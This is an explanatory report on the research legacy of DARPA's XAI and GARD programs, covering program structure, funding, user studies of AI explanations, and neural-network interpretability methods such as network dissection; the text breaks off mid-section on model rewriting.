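# What became of explainability and robustness research after DARPA's XAI and GARD programs ended

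## The two programs and how a DARPA program ends

Explainable AI (XAI) and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) were research programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that pays universities, companies and laboratories to work on technology the military may want in the future. XAI ran from 2017 to 2021, and its research teams looked for ways to make machine learning systems give users understandable reasons for what they did. DARPA announced GARD in 2019 and planned to wind it down in fiscal 2024. Its teams looked for ways to stop attackers from fooling machine learning systems with doctored inputs. Both programs belong to AI assurance, which is work that produces evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in use. DARPA set a fixed length for each program before research began, so participants knew from the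 start that the funding would end.

The aim of *explainability* is to give a system's users reasons for its outputs that they can understand and act on. For example, if a bank tells a customer that it rejected her loan application because her card debt is too high for her income, she knows what to change, even though she knows nothing about the inside of the bank's model. *Interpretability* is the study of what a model computes, often by examining its internal parts. A researcher might find that one unit in a photo-sorting app's neural network becomes active whenever a picture contains a wheel. This finding explains part of the computation, but the owner of the photos may have no use for it. XAI funded both kinds of work under the word "explainable".

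An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The usual example is a road sign. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a self-driving car's vision system that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a human driver would have read it easily. *Transition* is the Pentagon's word for handing a program's results to an organization that will use or maintain them. If students build a bus-tracking app and the city's bus company takes over the servers and the bug reports, the app has made a transition. If the company declines, the app works only until a phone update breaks it, because no one is maintaining it.

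### How a DARPA program works

DARPA was founded in 1958. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes the agency's job as spurring the development of technologies that keep the US military technically superior. DARPA does this mostly through programs. A program manager, appointed for a limited term, designs each program, chooses whom to fund and oversees the work. A four-year program can easily outlast its designer's time in the job, as happened with both XAI and GARD.

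A program starts with study inside the agency. For XAI, DARPA spent about a year surveying researchers and comparing possible strategies. The agency then publishes a call for proposals, known as a Broad Agency Announcement, which sets out the problem, the schedule and the deliverables. It may also hold a "proposers day" at which the program manager briefs potential bidders. DARPA calls the winning bidders *performers*. Several performers usually work on the same problem in parallel, and a separate evaluator measures how well they do. DARPA's call for GARD, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), barred any organization that won a research award from also winning the evaluation award, so that no team would evaluate its own work.

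DARPA budgeted XAI as applied research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning 2016), a briefing for bidders by the program's first manager, gives the Pentagon's definition of applied research as study to determine "the means by which a recognized and specific need may be met". Developing and integrating hardware and software for field tests is a separate category with its own funds. A team funded by XAI therefore had money to find out how a military user might get an explanation, but it had no obvious claim on money to keep a tool running in service afterwards and needed someone else who wanted the tool enough to pay for that.

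This is why program managers look for a transition partner. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which ran both programs, discussed this at a public event in March 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes him as saying that DARPA works "very early in the research pipeline, typically", and reports his view that an organization able to share tools across the whole Defense Department makes a natural partner. He was referring to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), formed in 2022, which received some of GARD's tools.

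Under DARPA's 2016 call for XAI proposals, the program's final delivery was to be a library of software modules for building explainable systems. After the program, the modules would be "available for further refinement and transition into defense or commercial applications", according to the passage reproduced in the forum post *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*. In that passage, DARPA did not name an organization that would do the refining.

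### Explainable AI

DARPA formulated XAI in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by people who managed and evaluated XAI. David Gunning designed the program. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, is dated August 10, 2016, and Gunning briefed bidders the next day.

He built the briefing around questions a user might ask a machine: why did you do that, why not something else, when can I trust you, and how do I correct an error? He had in mind users who depend on the system's output. One example was an analyst who must decide which recommendations to pursue from software that searches huge collections of video and text. Another was an operator who must decide which future missions to give an autonomous drone. DARPA's program page at the time, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, called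 explainable machine learning essential if "future warfighters" were to understand and appropriately trust such systems.

The design rested on an assumption about machine learning that many researchers then shared. The most accurate methods, above all deep neural networks, seemed to be the hardest to explain, and easily explained methods such as decision trees seemed to be less accurate. Gunning wanted a range of techniques along that trade-off, and he invited three approaches:

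- modify deep networks so that they learn features a person can recognize ("deep explanation");
- build models whose structure is readable from the outset ("interpretable models");
- treat any existing model as a black box and fit a simpler, explainable model to its behavior ("model induction").

Each technical team had to supply both a model and an explanation interface, so Gunning asked for teams that paired machine learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction. He expected eight to twelve teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. Another team, most likely from universities, would summarize what psychologists know about explanation and turn it into a computational model that could predict whether an explanation would work.

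Work on XAI began in May 2017 with eleven technical teams, one psychology team, and the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. DARPA planned an 18-month phase in which the teams would demonstrate their systems on test problems of their own choosing, then a 30-month phase in which they would all work on problems set by the evaluator in data analysis and autonomous control. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reported that the teams had completed the first of the four years in May 2018 and were testing whether their explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance.

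The program's leaders came to think that they would learn more from many different problem areas than from one shared set, so they replaced the planned head-to-head comparison with separate studies by each team. The planned computational model of explanation proved too ambitious, and the psychology team produced descriptive models instead. Because the teams had not all worked on the same problems, an engineer looking through XAI's output in 2022 could find many techniques but no single comparison of all the teams' work that showed which was best.

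Gunning managed the program until 2019, about its midpoint. Turek, a program manager in the Information Innovation Office since July 2018, then ran it until it ended. The final deliverable was the XAI Toolkit, a public collection of the program's code, papers and lessons.

### Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception

DARPA held the proposers day for GARD on February 6, 2019, published the call for proposals on February 12 and accepted them until April 11. Hava Siegelmann was the program's first manager. In the call, DARPA said that researchers would publish a defense against one kind of attack, others would find a way around it, and opinion had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about whether defense could ever catch up. The agency excluded proposals for defenses against single attacks. It wanted theory explaining why models are vulnerable, defenses that held against broad classes of attack,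 and a realistic way to test those defenses.

GARD had two technical areas. One covered defense theories and algorithms, and DARPA expected to make several awards in it. The other covered the evaluation framework and would go to a single team. The program was scheduled to run for 48 months, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Every research team had to work on still images and also on audio or video. The tests would start with ordinary color pictures and move on to other image types, such as infrared. The program covered attacks such as poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and physical tampering, such as putting stickers on a street sign.

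DARPA put the invention of new attacks out of scope for GARD, so performers could use only published attacks, including any that appeared during the program. This rule kept the money on defense, but it also meant that the difficulty of GARD's tests depended on what outsiders published.

On its program page (*GARD*), DARPA credits researchers from five organizations with the program's shared software, data and training materials: Two Six Technologies (a defense contractor), IBM, MITRE (a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government), the University of Chicago and Google Research. Other organizations may also have worked on the program. DARPA (2021) announced the public release of GARD's testbed, datasets and tools in December 2021, more than two years before the program's planned wind-down, whereas Gunning's schedule had XAI's teams hand over their toolkits in that program's last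 months. GARD's earlier release gave outsiders time to use the tools while the developers still had DARPA funding to fix them.

Siegelmann left before the program ended. By May 2022, the Pentagon's testing office listed Bruce Draper as project lead (DOT&E's *GARD*, 2022). Alvaro Velasquez may have been a third manager. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) quotes him on the program's aims and describes him as a program manager at the agency. This is weak evidence that he ran GARD, especially since the article dates the program's announcement to January 2022, almost three years too late.

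### What the programs cost

Each year DARPA sends Congress a justification book that lists each program's funding for the past, current and coming years. The figures for XAI come from the 2018 and 2019 editions of DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*. The US fiscal year ends on September 30, so fiscal 2017 covered only the first five months of XAI's research.

| XAI, millions of dollars | DARPA (February 2018) | DARPA (March 2019) |
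|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2017 | 11.090 | – |
| Fiscal 2018 | 18.446 | 17.446 |
| Fiscal 2019 | 22.000 (request) | 18.830 |
| Fiscal 2020 | – | 26.050 (request) |

XAI received about $47 million from fiscal 2017 through 2019, based on the later figure for each year. If Congress granted the 2020 request in full, the total would be about $73 million, not including the program's last months. These amounts fit Gunning's plan, since eleven teams at his rates would cost between $9 million and $22 million a year, excluding the psychology team and the evaluation. The 2020 number is better treated as an upper estimate than as actual spending, because the 2019 request and the later figure for that year differed by more than $3 million.

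Fewer public funding figures are available for GARD than for XAI. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the program was ending. The $10 million was for GARD's closing year, and earlier years may have cost more, so the figure does not show that GARD was smaller than XAI.

Both programs were small by DARPA's standards. Congress gave the agency $3.8 billion for fiscal 2022, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster ‘critical’ defense technologies*, and the agency sought $412 million for AI alone the following year. Both programs ended on schedule, not because DARPA was losing interest in AI, so their endings don't show how it judged the research. The budget project that contained XAI grew from $69 million in fiscal 2018 to a requested $161 million in fiscal 2020 as the agency started new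 AI programs, and XAI's share of it fell from a quarter to about a sixth. When GARD's funding line went to zero, the White House was asking for a further $310 million for a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI.

### What "ended" means

A research program can end when its last contract expires, its last budget line closes or its last software is released, and these dates may be years apart.

The end of XAI here means the close of its four-year research schedule. Gunning's 2016 plan scheduled the final meeting and the acceptance of the toolkits for spring 2021, and the timeline in his 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, ran through fiscal 2021. The retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues and the toolkit's website, XAITK, both date the program's end to 2021. Some teams may have closed their contracts a few months earlier or later.

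This report dates GARD's end by its last budget line, in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), when DARPA planned to finish the handovers. That roughly matches the original design, since a 48-month program with proposals due in April 2019 could not have finished before spring 2023. Some GARD research may have continued into 2025, because performers can still spend money the government has already committed to them after a budget line closes.

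Anyone with the time and skill can keep updating open-source code after the sponsor has left, so neither program's end date marks a last release. By October 2026, XAI had been over for about five years and GARD for about two, so a missing successor or an idle piece of software is stronger evidence of a limited legacy for XAI than for GARD.

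## Testing explanations on people, before and after 2021

Researchers have to try an explanation on people to find out whether it helps them. Checking that the software runs and that its output matches what the model computed doesn't show this. In a November 2017 update on XAI, Gunning included "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" among the questions users would ask an AI system. To test whether explanations answered such questions, XAI's teams ran *user studies*, experiments that measure whether people understand, predict or use an AI system better when they get explanations.

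### How a user study works

To test whether explanations help people, a researcher first chooses a task, such as diagnosing patients or deciding when to let a drone fly itself. She recruits people who resemble the system's eventual users and randomly assigns them to groups. The control group works with the AI system alone, and the other groups work with the same system plus an explanation. Because the assignment is random, she can attribute a large enough difference in results to the explanations.

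She also has to decide what to measure. Most studies use one or more of these:

- *Understanding.* Participants describe how the system works, and the researcher grades the description. Psychologists call a person's internal picture of a system a *mental model*.
- *Prediction.* Participants say what the system will do next, before they see it.
- *Trust.* Participants fill in a questionnaire, or the researcher counts how often they follow the system's advice. More trust isn't always better. If the system is right in eight cases out of ten, a person who follows it in all ten trusts it too much.
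- *Joint performance.* The researcher scores how well the person and the system do the task together.

A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may raise trust and lower performance.

A team at Oregon State University ran a study of this kind for XAI. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, in which 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game called 4-Towers. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a board with four quadrants and had to choose which quadrant to attack. The control group got no explanations. A second group saw saliency maps, which are heat maps showing the parts of the board that most affected the agent's choice. A third saw bar charts of the rewards the agent expected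 from each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the charts.

After a tutorial, participants predicted what the agent would do at each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, they saw what it did, along with whatever explanation their group received. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers graded these descriptions.

Only the group that saw both maps and charts wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. The reward charts helped more with prediction than the saliency maps did, but success rates varied widely from one decision to the next in every group. The researchers found no evidence that any group improved with practice, and they concluded that no single explanation was best for all people and all situations.

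How researchers scored the predictions may have contributed to the messy results. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Oregon State project, later ran an experiment with 69 participants and warned that traditional ways of measuring how well people predict an AI system can mislead. They tried a newer measure to find out which people their explanations served well, and when.

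### Giving people a procedure as well as an explanation

After 4-Towers, the Oregon State team suspected that the agent was part of the problem. It had learned which actions worked but had no model of how the game would unfold, so people had little to help them form a coherent picture of its reasoning. The team built a new agent for a custom version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. This agent planned by predicting its own moves, its opponent's replies and the results, and participants could see part of that look-ahead on screen. In a small study with 11 people in each group, those who saw the look-ahead made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those who saw explanations without it.

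The researchers also noticed that participants were using up effort working out how to read the explanations. To reduce this effort, they adapted the *after-action review*, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. A facilitator leads soldiers through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what they should learn from it. The Oregon State version asks similar questions about an AI agent's decisions.

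In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken an AI course. Participants watched the agent lose a game and looked for flaws in its reasoning at two points. The researchers already knew of ten errors in the explanations. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain type in the next round, even though the opponent had only one building that could make them, and it could make only one per round.

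Both groups saw the same explanations. The review group had to say why they thought the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the look-ahead before starting another, and they could label the problems they found. The comparison group answered fewer questions and moved around the display as they liked.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
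| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten errors found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that were real errors) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review group's recall was almost three times as high. Khanna and colleagues also say its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. The gain in precision was barely statistically significant. The review group also spent more time on the task, which may explain some of its advantage.

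Even with the review, participants missed more than three quarters of the errors on average. The researchers had made the task easier by exaggerating some of the errors, which people in pilot sessions had rarely spotted. Every participant had explanations, so the experiment is evidence for the review procedure but cannot show how people would have done without explanations.

Dodge and colleagues concluded from the whole series that explaining an AI system is a form of education. A teacher chooses material to suit the pupil and the goal, and gets the pupil to work through it actively. If they are right, an organization that takes over a program's explanation software will also need a procedure for its staff to follow when using it.

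Researchers in this area found other funding as XAI was closing. Khanna and colleagues' article, published in February 2022, acknowledges both DARPA and an institute for AI in agriculture supported by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture.

### Brittle agents and stubborn users

Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, worked on XAI with researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University. The team ran into problems before it had any explanations to show users. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained an agent to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies skillfully. The team wanted to generate *counterfactual* explanations, which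 state what would have happened if circumstances were different, for example that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would have kept going straight if the enemy had not been there.

The explanations made no sense, and after a long search for bugs in their own software, the researchers began to suspect the agent. They removed enemies, marked patches of the board as already covered, and moved the player to new positions. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule for choosing between moves. The researchers compared it to an actor whose only explanation for storming out of a room is that the script told him to.

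XAI's designers had assumed that the most accurate models were hard to explain, but the Amidar agent scored highly and had almost nothing to explain. The team found the same weakness, to different degrees, in agents trained by other methods. After training on 10,000 variants of the game CoinRun, an agent trained with the Amidar agent's method coped with 80 percent of unfamiliar variants, and one trained with a rival method coped with 90 percent. When a system's explanations are incoherent, engineers could check whether the system works outside its training conditions before trying to improve the explanations.

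For its final user study, the team moved to StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with two squads of marines and could hand one squad to an AI agent. The researchers planted faults that made the agent do badly in about a third of the attacks. One fault made it stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A participant who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere before handing the agent a squad.

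The researchers recorded scores and mental models when people played alone, when they had the agent but no explanations, and after they received explanations. Both improved with explanations, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them.

Participants' existing beliefs were hard to shift. They had all played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and expected the agent to behave like the reliable computer opponents in commercial games. Some no longer wanted to use it after seeing a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but still rejected it, because no human player would fail that way. Many described the agent as scared or overwhelmed when it was following a simple rule. To correct these ideas, the experimenters had to teach participants how to use the explanations, as the Oregon State team had. They walked participants through the display and had them read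 explanations aloud and reflect on them.

The improvement in this study is good evidence that explanations can help, but the conditions were favorable. Unlike the Amidar agent's failures, the planted faults followed short rules that could be explained in a sentence. The same people also played before and after the explanations, so practice may have contributed. Druce and colleagues do not give the number of participants in this paper, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

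### What the program concluded

About 12,700 people took part in XAI's user studies, according to the 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. Researchers guided about 1,900 through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The total does not show how often explanations worked, and the results of the teams' separate studies do not combine into a single estimate.

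After the program's leaders dropped the common test problems, the evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory needed another way to compare the teams. Led by Eric Vorm, they developed an *explanation scoring system* for the final year. It graded the design of each user study, including the task, the choice of users, the explanations and how they were displayed, the hypothesis, and how the data were collected and analyzed. A high score meant that readers had reason to believe a study's result, whether or not the explanation had helped anyone.

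The psychology team first surveyed a broad range of research on explanation. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues wrote that the team's planned computational model proved "a bridge too far", but the evaluators drew on its descriptive models when planning user studies.

Robert Hoffman and others on the psychology team published a set of measures in 2018, which *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) summarizes. Developers use a checklist to judge an explanation before release, and researchers then measure users' satisfaction, mental models, curiosity, trust and performance. Hoffman's group included curiosity because an explanation can prompt people to look further but can also make them stop looking while their mental model is still wrong.

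In the retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues called user studies "still the gold standard for assessing explanations". They found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. They said no explanation method suited everyone, since a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient. They also cited a finding from the University of California, Berkeley, that users trusted a system more when it could take their advice as well as explain itself.

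They were less satisfied with measurement, and wrote that developers still needed well-established, easy-to-use measures. They had run or evaluated the program, so their praise calls for some caution. Their admission that measurement remained unfinished is easier to believe because it counted against their work.

### Did later researchers use the program's methods?

Kim and colleagues' review is the best available evidence. In November 2023 they searched five databases and found 1,655 papers, of which 73 met their criteria. Each of the 73 had tested at least two conditions on people, such as an explanation and no explanation, or two types of explanation. All but five of the 73 appeared in 2021 or later.

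The apparent sharp rise in user testing just as XAI ended came while the whole field was growing. The number of papers that met the criteria rose from 20 in 2021 to 28 in most of 2023, but the number that matched the search rose from 291 to 637, so the share that qualified fell from about 7 percent to about 4 percent. User studies were also more common during XAI than these counts suggest. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey with different selection rules, covers 97 papers from the previous five years that tested explanations on people.

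Only 19 of the 73 papers Kim and colleagues reviewed used a questionnaire or other instrument that also appeared in another paper in the set. Four used Hoffman's satisfaction scale, one fewer than used the most popular instrument, a trust questionnaire originally written for online shopping. The published satisfaction scale had nine items, each answered on a three-point scale. Two of the four studies used eight items and five points, another used five items and seven points, and the fourth gave no details. Readers therefore can't compare average scores across these studies.

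The program's scoring system was not among the nine shared instruments that Kim and colleagues found in their review. This is only weak evidence that nobody used the system, because it was meant for people judging a study and might not appear in the study itself. The review also left out heat maps on images and agents that explain their own actions. XAI teams had worked on both, so the review may have missed the researchers most likely to follow those teams.

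Researchers continued to produce new questionnaires. *Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI on Human Agent Interaction* (2022) presents one intended to allow consistent comparison across studies. It covers transparency, usability and whether a person can work out what the system would do. In 2023, Hoffman's group published a shorter version of its satisfaction scale, with seven items and five-point answers. Each questionnaire may be good, but every new one makes it less likely that two studies will use the same one.

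In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars, to design experiments that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus* (2025), by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on the meeting. In a talk called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow returned to what she called the original vision of 2016, the year of DARPA's call. That vision was to explain a decision and the reasoning behind it, improve the user's knowledge of the system, and help people without AI expertise trust it appropriately. She argued that researchers had still not settled on consistent ways to measure these aims and that many never tested their explanations on people.

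Another speaker, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth, had counted nearly 250 properties that researchers proposed for evaluating explanations, across 160 publications. Many overlapped or were the same property under different names. Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University, who also spoke, noted that researchers had rarely repeated one another's experiments.

The participants also examined a published classification of evaluation criteria and listed what it lacked or defined poorly. Their list included trust, users' satisfaction with explanations, and the joint performance of people and AI systems. Hoffman's group had proposed ways to measure all three seven years earlier. The report cites Hoffman's satisfaction and trust scales, so the participants knew of that work, but they still saw a need for new questions about how well people believe they understand a system.

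The field arguably absorbed XAI's main lesson. Researchers now commonly accept that an explanation has to work for a particular user and task, and the Dagstuhl participants recommended comparing what people think they understand with what they can show they understand. Hoffman's scales were still in use several years after publication. It is hard to say how much of this is due to DARPA, because others were pushing in the same direction. Kim and colleagues point to the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

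The case against is stronger for the program's specific methods. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, still describes evaluation as too technical and too little focused on users. Researchers adopted the idea of testing explanations on people more readily than any shared method for doing so. XAI was a weak model for a shared method because its own teams had worked on separate problems with separate measures. Common test problems would have tested each team's ideas more crudely, but they would have given later researchers a baseline for comparison.

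### Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Kim and colleagues reviewed studies that compared explanations with no explanations and found mixed results. Some researchers found a benefit and others found none. In other studies, explanations helped only certain groups of users, improved only some of the measures, or helped in one format but not another. This fits what the Oregon State team found with 4-Towers, where people's understanding improved significantly only when they saw both kinds of explanation.

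Of the 77 user studies reported in the 73 papers, 46 measured trust in the system, 31 measured understanding of it and only 20 measured how well people did the task. The review's search terms included words related to trust and understanding, which probably inflated the first two figures. Even so, most of this research would not help a hospital find out whether explanations lead to better diagnoses, since higher trust helps patients only if doctors trust the system when it is right.

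The choice of participants is another problem. In 33 of the 77 studies, the participants were laypeople who would never use the system. Studies with professional users, such as doctors and teachers, averaged only 24 participants. Researchers can miss a modest but useful improvement in a group that small.

More recent reviews have not settled the question. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a systematic review of the evidence with a framework for future research.

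Language models have changed the explanations people are likely to see. XAI's teams mostly tried to show what a model had computed, while a chatbot can write a plausible justification for almost any answer. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended explanations that argue for a conclusion, even if they don't describe how the model reached it. His group has the language model evaluate each fact and step in its own argument, so that a user can find the faulty step when the answer is wrong. He also proposed testing whether an explanation helps people predict the system's other answers, much as the Oregon State team had done with game moves.

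One question-answering experiment with 136 participants compared explanations made by people with the output of ChatGPT and of methods that highlight important words. Participants found the human highlighting more helpful than the machine highlighting. But those who put more trust in the AI system and its explanations tended to do worse on the task, and the researchers suggested that helpful explanations can lower performance by supporting wrong answers. They would have missed this if they had only asked participants how helpful the explanations were.

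## Finding concepts inside neural networks, before and after 2021

Some XAI researchers studied the models more than the people using them. A team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN Technologies, with members from MIT, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Texas at Austin, worked on a system that would answer questions about pictures and video. The team wanted to match individual neurons in the network to concepts so that the system could explain its answers. In Gunning and Aha's example, the system would tell a user that it saw a bicycle because it had detected wheels and handlebars.

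The matching method, *network dissection*, came from an MIT group that included David Bau, Bolei Zhou and Antonio Torralba. Bau first worked on labeling the parts of image networks and later on changing facts stored in language models. His papers are the best place to look for a link between XAI and *mechanistic interpretability*, the current effort to work out step by step how neural networks compute their outputs.

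### How network dissection works

A network that recognizes images consists of layers of *units*. Each unit checks the image for a pattern and produces a coarse grid of numbers, called activations, which are high where it detects the pattern. The network learns these patterns during training, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they are. Researchers can look at the images that activate a unit most strongly and describe what they have in common, but this takes too long for a large network.

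Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job. They merged five collections of labeled images into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg can have the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". To find a unit's concept, a researcher takes these steps:

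1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, score the overlap between the marked pixels and the pixels with that label.
5. Give the unit the label with the highest score, as long as the score is above 0.04.

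The score is called *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

M(x) is the set of pixels that the unit marks in image x, and L(x) is the set labeled with the concept. The top sum counts pixels in both sets, and the bottom sum counts pixels in either.

Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels in a photo of a bicycle, 200 pixels are labeled "wheel", and 60 pixels are in both sets. The union is 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 pixels, so the score for this photo alone is 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25. In a second photo, which has no wheels, the unit marks 20 pixels. These add nothing to the intersection and 20 to the union, so the score for both photos together is 60 ÷ 260, about 0.23.

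The threshold in the second step keeps scores low for large objects, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. If a concept fills 10 percent of all pixels and a unit marks 0.5 percent, all of them inside the concept, the unit scores only 0.05.

Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels for units in AlexNet, an early image network, using only units that people had been able to interpret. In the last layer tested, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent. The automatic labels did worse partly because the method cannot recognize a concept that is missing from Broden, its dictionary of concepts.

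A second experiment tested whether single units were the right thing to label. Some earlier researchers had found that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues mixed the outputs of 256 AlexNet units so that each new output combined all the old ones. The rest of the network can be adjusted to reverse this mixing exactly, so no accuracy is lost. But the method found 80 percent fewer different concepts after the mixing, which meant that concepts were aligned with individual units more than chance would explain.

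In these networks, accuracy was a poor guide to how many units a person could label, which complicated DARPA's assumption that the most accurate models were the hardest to explain. Deeper and generally more accurate networks had units that matched more concepts. But batch normalization, a common training technique, sharply reduced the number of concepts matched by AlexNet's units while raising its accuracy slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent.

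### Do the labeled units matter?

A unit that responds to snow might play no part in the network's decision that a photo shows a ski resort. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined other researchers' finding that removing units that responded to a single class of image reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units did, which cast doubt on the importance of such units.

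Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how switching off units affected a network's ability to recognize each class. They used VGG-16, a network that sorted photos into 365 types of scene, and switched off units in a 512-unit layer by setting their outputs to zero. The first column of results below shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would score 50 percent. The second shows its accuracy at choosing among all 365 types, where guessing would score 0.27 percent.

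| Units switched off | Ski resorts | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Switching off the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts cut accuracy on that scene to 64.0 percent. Dissection had labeled those units as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. For the other scenes, switching off the 20 most important units for each one cut accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0 percent. The earlier finding could therefore be correct but misleading, because losing a few units can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average over hundreds.

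The network had also learned concepts that were not among its training labels. The labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet one unit could identify airplanes in a different set of images with 85.6 percent accuracy, where guessing would again score 50 percent.

The researchers then used the units to study adversarial examples, GARD's subject. They altered a ski resort photo so slightly that a person would not notice, and the network classified it as a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds and sofas became more active where there was no furniture. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. This helps explain what an attack does to a network, but does not defend against it.

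### Dissecting image generators

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) had already extended the method to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce new images from random numbers. Generated images have no pixel labels, so the researchers used a second network to find the objects in each image, then calculated the same overlap score as before.

They also forced groups of units on and off and measured how much of an object appeared in each case. The difference was the units' average causal effect. A unit that is active wherever trees appear might only be correlated with them, but if turning it off makes the trees vanish, it helps to draw them.

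One practical use was repairing flawed images. The researchers took about ten minutes to find 20 units, out of 512, that produced visible flaws. Switching these off improved the standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals in 72.4 percent of judgments.

Other experiments showed the limits of this control. In generated conference rooms, the researchers could remove most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only got smaller. They could add a door to a building, and it took on a suitable size and style, but they could not add one to the sky or a tree. They suspected that later layers suppressed the misplaced door, but they did not know how. In the 2020 paper, they reported that the generator could draw large windows without activating the unit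 they had labeled "window". A unit's label can therefore be accurate without covering everything the network does with that concept.

### From switching off units to rewriting a rule

The next method, from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), was meant to change what a network had learned. One GAN that generated churches sometimes added text resembling a stock-photo watermark, because its training images included watermarked pictures. A sample of 1,000 images had 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most closely linked to the text removed all the middle watermarks but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left four, but the churches began to change. The new method removed every watermark with few other changes.

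It treats one layer of the network as a memory that stores pairs of *keys* and *values*. A key is the pattern of activations that represents a context, such as the top of a tower, and its value is the pattern that produces what belongs there, such as a spire. The layer's weights form a matrix W, and multiplying W by a key k gives approximately its value v.

To put a tree on top of every tower, the researchers need a new matrix that returns the tree's value for the tower's key and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. For a simple layer, the solution is:

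W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

W₀ is the old matrix, k* is the key to change, and C is calculated from all the keys in the memory. Λ is a list of numbers that makes the new matrix return the desired value. The added term is a *rank-one* matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

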